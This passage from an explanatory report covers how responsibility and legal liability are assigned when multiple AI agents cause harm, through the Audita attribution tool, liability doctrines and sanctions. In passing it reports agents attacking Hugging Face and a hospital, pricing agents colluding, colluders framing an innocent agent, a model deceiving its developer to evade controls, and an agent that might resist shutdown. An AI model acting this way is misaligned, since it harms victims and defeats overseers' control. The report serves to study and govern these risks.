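- **Grade.** It looks for actual causes among the remaining actions. Each cause gets a grade of 1 divided by the number of actions in it plus the number of facts held fixed. A's sale gets 1, and B's and C's sales get 1/2, the same as their degrees of responsibility.
- **Replay.** It reruns the episode without A's sale, and then without B's and C's. It reports a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin chosen in advance.

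The operator lists each agent's duties beforehand to deal with failures to act. Audita can then test what would have happened if D had blocked the sales, without repeating the test for every agent that might have blocked them.

An agent can cause harm without doing wrong. Audita calls an agent *involved* if it was part of a cause, and *culpable* only if it also broke one of its listed duties. The table applies these terms to the five agents, assuming a rule that no agent may try to sell more than 150 units a minute.

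| Agent | What it did | Degree | Broke a duty | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sold 200 units | 1 | Yes | Culpable |
| B and C | Sold 100 units each | 1/2 | No | Involved but not culpable |
| D | Failed to block the sales | 1 | Yes | Culpable |
| E | Tried to sell 200 units | 0 | Yes | Broke a rule but didn't cause the collapse |

An overseer might restrict A, D and E, while an engineer might also want B and C to coordinate their sales better. With a limit of 250 units instead of 150, A and E would have broken no rule, and only D would be culpable. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts the same, findings of culpability reversed in 69.8% of incidents. The operator should therefore write the duties before anything goes wrong and publish them with any verdict.

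### How well Audita works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents working on school math problems. Three agents solved each problem, another combined their answers, and others planned and checked the work. The researchers inserted faults and compared the degree of responsibility each method assigned to each agent with the true degree. The error in the table is the sum of these differences across agents, so lower is better.

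| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the right answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the right answers | 0.159 |

In at least 95% of the failures, an agent that got the problem wrong shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers and should have corrected for the mistake. A judge that names only one culprit therefore leaves out at least one responsible agent in these cases.

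The comparison favors Audita, though, because the "true" values follow the same definitions that Audita uses. In the trading example, correctly calculated Shapley shares would have an error of 1 by this metric, only because they measure something different.

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot-facility accidents based on 42 real accident reports. Audita assigned responsibility perfectly in all of its main tests. These results show that the software applies its definitions correctly, but not that everyone should accept them.

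In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". In another test, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to stop. When the list of suspects left out the agent that should have given the order, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. These judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and newer models may do better.

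Audita's advantage depends on rerunning episodes. On Who&When, which provides only logs, a simplified version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of runs. Ordinary judges using the same model scored between 41% and 51%.

### Inexact replays and slow searches

Investigators often can't exactly replay a model that runs on a developer's servers, so they have to rely on many reruns. If the price collapses in 90 of 100 ordinary reruns but in only 12 of 100 without A's sale, the sale probably mattered a great deal. Because the original run may have been unusual, Audita also reports how closely the agents' actions in the reruns match those in the log.

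Exact replay is difficult even for an operator with its own copy of the model. Processing several requests at once can change how the computer rounds numbers, which can change the model's answer. Du and Chen had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

Each additional action also doubles the computing time needed to search for causes. Audita can handle about eight actions in a second, so 20 would take more than an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. An exact search among the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be impossible. Investigators could treat each coordinator and its recruits as a single unit, but they would then learn nothing about responsibility within the unit.

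Audita also needs a moment at which the harm happened. The price of gloves in the earlier example rose gradually over four months, so the marketplace would have to choose a moment, such as the day the price passed $10. A different threshold could change which agents' price increases count as causes.

### Framing an innocent agent

Colluders can make an innocent agent an actual cause of harm. Suppose agent F posts a routine stock report every morning, and A, B and C secretly agree to sell only if the report appears. They sell, and the price collapses. This would not have happened without F's report, so F has a degree of responsibility of 1, and an accurate replay will confirm it. A tamper-evident log can't prevent this because every entry is true.

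Du and Chen tested this attack and a similar one, in which colluders set up a harm that only their victim could have prevented. In all 600 simulated incidents, the victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1. But Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no duty.

Audita also identified the attackers in every incident by replacing the suspects' behavior with that of rule-abiding agents and checking whether the victim's action still mattered. In the example, rule-abiding agents wouldn't wait for F's report before deciding to sell, so the report would no longer be a cause. This check requires the operator to specify in advance how a rule-abiding version of each agent would behave.

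Protecting innocent agents this way means that some harmful conduct will go unpunished. Du and Chen prove that if honest agents can make mistakes, no standard based only on an agent's own recorded conduct and inputs can both clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. Colluders can exploit this by staying within the written rules. If the glove marketplace has no rule against punishing a rival's price cuts, Audita could find that the agents were involved in raising prices but not that they were culpable.

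### When no single agent is responsible

Sometimes no individual agent is responsible for a harm. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, hold an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. In their example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time and both dump their waste, neither is responsible, because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway. Even if only one factory dumps its waste, it isn't responsible under this definition, because it couldn't have guaranteed that the other would hold back. Jiang and Naumov call such a case a *responsibility gap*.

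The trading agents would leave the same gap if selling just 100 units could collapse the price. Chockler and Halpern's method would still give each of the three sellers a degree of 1/3, so whether a gap exists depends on the definition of responsibility as well as the facts.

Having the agents act in turn can narrow the gap. Suppose factory B decides after factory A and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps its waste, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, and A couldn't have guaranteed their survival even by holding back. Nobody is then directly responsible for the deaths. But A is responsible for the gap, because if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order responsibility*.

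With three factories acting in turn, there can also be a gap at the second order, in which case the first factory is responsible at the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* agents acts once, in a known sequence, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. Real agents usually act many times and often simultaneously, so this guarantee doesn't cover most cases an overseer will face.

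Another option is to hold a group responsible. If the first of three factories doesn't dump its waste but the other two do, those two are the smallest group that could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov object that each member of a group can then blame the other. Second-order responsibility avoids this by singling out the second factory, which could have made the third one clearly responsible.

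The same reasoning applies to the team of agents that built the faulty sepsis program. If no coder was in charge of the whole program, perhaps no coder could have guaranteed that it was safe. But a manager agent that could have put one in charge, and didn't, would have second-order responsibility for the patients the program missed. If the operator never gave the manager that power, an investigator would have to look beyond the agents to the people who designed the team.

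## Dividing responsibility among operators, developers and platforms

An agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so a court has to decide which people and companies are responsible for what it did. Reid and colleagues separate this question from the question of which agent caused the damage, since an investigator may identify the agent and still not know who authorized it to act. Good records can answer both questions when one company governs every agent, but it becomes harder to establish who is responsible as the number of operators and models grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether existing liability rules suit AI agents, partly because outsiders have little information about how companies manage the risks.

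### Who could foresee, prevent and pay

Suppose a group of agents breaks into a hospital's computers and does $1 million of damage.

An operator that runs all the agents is usually the party best able to foresee and prevent an attack, because it sets their tasks, can read all their logs and can switch them off. But it may not be able to pay for the damage, since a company with two employees can rent a thousand agents. The developer probably can, though it may have known only that its model sometimes attacks other systems when it gets stuck. The July 2026 incident was simpler in this respect because OpenAI was both developer and operator.

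When several operators run copies of one model, each operator sees only its own agent. The developer is most likely to know that copies tend to make the same choices, and it can change all of them by retraining the model, but it may not know that they share an environment. The platform where they meet can see how the agents behave together without knowing how the model behaves elsewhere. The developer and the platform therefore each have part of the information needed to foresee coordinated misbehavior, and the operators may have had no warning.

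When the agents have several operators and run on different models, no developer can be sure of preventing the harm, because retraining one model leaves the others unchanged. The platform may be the only party that can see the pattern and pause every agent. If the agents meet on the open internet, there may be no such platform, and some operators may be in countries where the hospital has no practical way to sue.

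### Negligence, defective products and responsibility for an agent

In a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the damage. An operator that ignored an alert about its agents would be an obvious defendant. Du and Chen arrange Audita's findings under the same headings of duty, breach, causation and harm, but they describe the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to answer when the agents' behavior surprised their own developer.

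*Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists two main routes to holding developers liable. One is *unjust enrichment*, under which a court makes a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense. The other is product liability, which can make a developer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the developer was careful. A defect is hard to prove when each agent worked as designed and only their combination caused harm, and US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

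The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products released from December 9, 2026. A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if that defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If two companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

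However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A patient harmed by the faulty sepsis program described earlier might have a claim, but the hospital whose computers the agents attacked and the hospitals that overpaid for gloves would not. National laws on negligence and contract still apply to the hospitals' losses. But negligence law often excludes purely financial harm, so the best claim for the gloves would be under competition law.

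A third approach borrows from the law on employees and other human agents. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares and treated the employer as 64% responsible. If courts treated AI agents the same way, an operator would bear any share of fault a jury would otherwise have given to its agents.

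Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that under US agency law, a person is liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt considers this a useful model for AI, but warns that other parts of agency law could backfire. Liability often depends on how much control a person has over the agent, so an operator could try to escape liability by supervising its AI agents less.

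California has blocked the simplest version of that defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Operators and developers can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault, and these arguments may succeed in a case about many interacting agents.

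### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose a court finds the operator 50% at fault for the attack on the hospital, the developer 30% and the platform 20%. Under *proportional shares*, each pays only its own percentage. Under *joint and several liability*, the hospital can collect the full $1 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. The two rules ultimately divide the loss the same way if everyone can pay, but not if the operator is bankrupt.

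| | Operator pays | Developer pays | Platform pays | Hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all can pay | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Proportional shares, operator bankrupt | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability, operator bankrupt | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last row divides the operator's share between the other two parties in proportion to their fault, in a ratio of three to two. Nguyen and colleagues find that US law uses this method much more often than it splits an uncollectable share equally. In one case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the total.

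Many US states combine the two rules. In some, a defendant can owe the whole loss only if it is at least 51% at fault. Neither the developer nor the platform would meet that threshold, so the hospital would again receive only $500,000. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and those who deploy their systems according to relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

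Making each party pay only in proportion to its fault protects a platform that was barely at fault, but it also makes thinly funded operators attractive business partners, because the victim bears the loss if an operator goes bankrupt. Joint and several liability gives the developer and the platform a reason to check that operators are insured. It could also make a platform with 1% of the fault pay everything, which might discourage companies from hosting agents. As a compromise, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

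Potential liability is higher in price-fixing cases. Under US federal law, the victims can recover three times their loss from any one of the conspirators, and a conspirator that pays can't make the others contribute. A glove wholesaler found to have joined a conspiracy that cost buyers $1 million could therefore owe $3 million, however small its own sales were.

### A broker's duty to control its clients' orders

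Financial regulators use preventive rules as well as lawsuits after harm occurs. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker that gives clients access to an exchange to control the risks of their trading. Before orders reach the exchange, the broker's systems must reject any that exceed a client's credit limit or look like errors. The broker generally has to control these systems itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. It also has to monitor completed trades for manipulation, since layering can seldom be detected from a single order.

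The rule doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

Brokers must also supervise their staff. The SEC can punish a firm that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent violations by people under its supervision. The firm has a defense if it had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and had no good reason to think staff were ignoring them. An AI agent isn't a person under this rule, but FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its own rules, which include a duty to supervise, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

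A similar duty would suit a marketplace for AI agents, especially when the agents use different models and only the marketplace can see them all. The glove marketplace could check each agent's authorization, limit how fast it can change prices, and screen the results for collusion. *Operational Agency* argues that a platform makes a choice about safety when it lets agents interact without moderation, and that courts could judge this choice by the same duty of care as a developer's choice to leave out a content filter.

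There is also an economic argument for such a duty. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a company bears the whole cost of better monitoring while others get most of the benefit, so companies will tend to spend too little on it. Security may also be only as good as the weakest participant's. A platform can require everyone to meet the same minimum standard. But the duty has to match what the platform can see. Lek had warnings from other brokers, exchanges and FINRA, whereas a marketplace may be unable to see messages its sellers' agents exchange elsewhere.

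### Shared pricing software and RealPage

Competition law usually requires some kind of agreement or contact between rivals. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, applies it to four kinds of conduct by AI agents:

- **Agents that carry out a human cartel.** The people who made the agreement are clearly responsible.
- **Rivals that hand their pricing to one shared system.** Authorities have often held the users responsible, since they chose to rely on a common source.
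- **Separate agents that each follow rivals' prices on instruction.** The harm may be real, but there may be no agreement to punish.
- **Agents that learn to collude by themselves.** Responsibility is least clear here, particularly if the agents never communicated.

In the third and fourth cases, the rules may not apply at all. The firm thinks that if the agents did communicate with each other, authorities could hold the people in charge responsible for not installing safeguards, though this would be new.

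The EU's highest court ruled in *Eturas* (2016) on Lithuanian travel agencies that used a common booking system, which capped the discounts they could offer. The court held that an agency could be liable if it knew about the cap and didn't publicly distance itself from it. By this reasoning, a warning from the glove marketplace could help establish liability, because a wholesaler that carried on afterward could no longer say it didn't know.

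US courts have disagreed about whether competitors that use the same pricing software can be sued for restraining trade. In 2024, a lower court let renters proceed with a claim over rental software from Yardi. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program from another company, because using the same supplier isn't an agreement to restrain trade.

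The largest dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters accused RealPage and many landlords of using the software to fix prices. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The settlements create a $359,925,000 fund for people who rented from landlords licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies also agreed to change their business practices.

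Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported on November 3 that a federal court had approved the settlement. One legal expert told Strupp that the settlement is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The US Justice Department announced a separate settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Under that settlement, the software can't use rivals' private data to set current rents, and any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least a year old.

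Governments have also been settling with individual landlords. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two other landlords (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*), and the property manager Willow Bridge settled with the Justice Department (Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

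These settlements show that sharing private data through a pricing tool is expensive to defend, but they don't establish that it is illegal. They offer even less guidance on copies of one model. Three glove wholesalers that use the same model and keep their data separate resemble the Las Vegas hotels. If a pricing tool gave each wholesaler's agent the others' costs and stock levels, the case would be more like the one against RealPage.

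### Competing views of who should answer

Kolt proposes that lawmakers allocate liability according to which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. A party's ability to prevent harm depends on its access to information, such as safety test results, and its power to change the agent's design or operation. This test doesn't require a complete account of how the agents influenced each other, but its two parts can point to different companies. In the arrangement with several models, the platform might have been able to stop the attack on the hospital but not to pay for the damage, while the developers could pay but had no practical way to stop the attack. Kolt doesn't say how to weigh the two parts against each other. One solution would be to require the platform to carry insurance, so that the party able to prevent the harm could also pay for it.

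Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible. Burgess argues that a model only offers advice, that the agent's software decides whether to act on it, and that each party is responsible for what it chooses to accept from the one before. This rule is simple and fits one operator with many agents. It is less convincing when several operators each run one agent, because none of them can see what the agents do together. Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere could shift the blame and that complicated cases may need a compromise among several parties.

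Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a firm. If a company's departments jointly cause an accident, the victim can sue the company without proving which employee was at fault. A similar rule for agents would avoid most of the difficulty of dividing responsibility among them. When one operator runs the whole group, that operator is already such a firm. But when the agents belong to rival wholesalers, the group has no bank account or directors, and no owner has agreed to answer for the others.

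A platform could adopt measures that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need a verified legal owner. Before taking on high-risk work, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which would go to the victim or an insurance pool if the agent behaved maliciously or negligently. Insurers could charge riskier agents more or refuse to cover them. Victims could then collect from a common fund, and the operators could dispute their shares of the liability afterward.

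Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the worst cases leave "no defensible causal chain" to which a court could attach liability. A failure can spread through agents that each behaved properly, so no single cause is close enough to the harm for a court to rely on. Collusion can emerge without anyone intending it. An attacker can combine models that all work as specified, so none is defective. Some harms appear only in statistics, as when thousands of customers each pay slightly too much and none can prove that a particular price was unfair.

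These are serious problems for the usual kinds of claim, but they don't rule out every kind. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete, cases where the decisive step is hard to find, and cases where there is no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to do harm. Better records can help with the first two. In the third, they say, only the whole set of agents can be the cause, which is an argument for some form of group liability.

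Courts have also divided losses without proof of a full causal chain. In 1980, California's supreme court considered a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had made identical versions, and the victims couldn't tell whose their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A similar rule could make operators pay in proportion to their agents' sales, but it would be harder to justify because the drug was known to be harmful, whereas some of the glove agents might have done nothing wrong.

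### How people divide the blame

Juries and legislators bring intuitions to these questions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested such intuitions in five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

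| What happened | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |

When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person's rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30. People therefore seem to hold a human more responsible than an AI for the same decision.

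In another experiment, the story also included a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. Including the developer lowered the user's rating but barely affected the AI's. The user's rating also fell, from 51 to 25, when the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. An operator could benefit from this in court by describing its system as a collection of parts from different suppliers.

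The results suggest that juries may be lenient toward operators that give agents broad goals. This is a concern because an ordinary instruction to maximize profit was enough to produce high prices in the experiments described earlier. But the study used one crime and at most two AI components, so it doesn't show how people would judge a large group of agents.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people divide blame when the law doesn't let them assign any to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about accidents involving generative AI. Of those whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

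One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, and the second time assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and none to the AI. If the loss were $1 million and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of fault, this change would cost the victim $150,000. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. In 26 responses, the victim or user received more than a proportional division of that share would explain. A rule that automatically assigned the AI's share to the company that deployed it would prevent this.

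### Duties to report incidents

Victims and regulators can't assign responsibility for an incident they never hear about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report, starting January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day.

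These laws focus on catastrophic risks. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The duties also fall on developers, so none of these laws would require a wholesaler to report that its pricing agent had joined a cartel. A marketplace could fill this gap by requiring operators to report incidents promptly as a condition of access.

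### Sanctions and leniency

Sanctions deter misconduct by making it unprofitable for companies or by punishing the individuals responsible. Idowu and colleagues give the example of two Australian waste companies that agreed to raise prices. A court fined them A$30 million and A$3.5 million and banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years. AI agents don't value money or freedom by default. Kolt warns against training them to do so, because an agent with its own financial interests could act against its operator, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

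| Sanction | Who or what it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or damages | Operator, developer or platform | A bankrupt company can't pay |
| Ban on managing companies | Individual executives | Requires proof of personal responsibility |
| Forfeited deposit | Operator | Honest small operators may be unable to afford one |
| Loss of tools, memory or private messages | Agent | May also prevent useful work |
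| Suspension or ban from the platform | Agent | The operator can return with a modified copy |

The size of a deposit should depend on how often the marketplace can prove collusion. If collusion would earn a wholesaler $10,000 and the marketplace proves 45% of cases, the deposit has to exceed about $22,000 to make collusion unprofitable on average. A marketplace that proved only 5% of cases would need a deposit of more than $200,000.

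Penalties can also change how an agent behaves if they are part of its training. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude. The researchers penalized any algorithm that priced above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they raised the penalty. This worked because the algorithms were still learning. A language-model agent won't learn from a penalty unless someone retrains it or puts the penalty in its instructions or memory.

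Leniency for companies should be easier to adapt, because a wholesaler does care about fines. The first to report a cartel could escape punishment, so each wholesaler would have a reason to check its own agent's logs before its rivals checked theirs. However, an operator may not recognize tacit collusion in the logs. The marketplace could help by publishing its tests for collusion and giving credit for honest but mistaken reports.

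Rewarding the agents themselves is more speculative. Idowu and colleagues suggest adding agents whose only job is to watch for collusion, or offering ordinary agents a bounty for reports that an overseer confirms. Checking reports could take a lot of resources, and colluding agents might learn to punish any agent that reports them.

A rule proposed by Banerjee in 2023, and also described by Idowu and colleagues, tries to remove sellers' fear of retaliation for cutting prices. The overseer guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. In the earlier glove example, a wholesaler that started a ten-day price war earned $850 instead of $1,100. If the marketplace topped up its income to $100 a day during the price war, it would earn $1,250, so undercutting would be profitable. Each wholesaler would then want to cut its price first, and in theory prices would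 fall without the marketplace paying anything.

The marketplace would need to know that the original price was collusive. Otherwise, it might subsidize a price war between honest sellers. Colluders could also stage price wars and share the payments, so the guarantee would have to be small enough to make that unprofitable. But unlike asking agents to confess, the rule can work on an agent that has learned to keep prices high without any notion of a cartel, because the agent can still learn that cutting prices is profitable.
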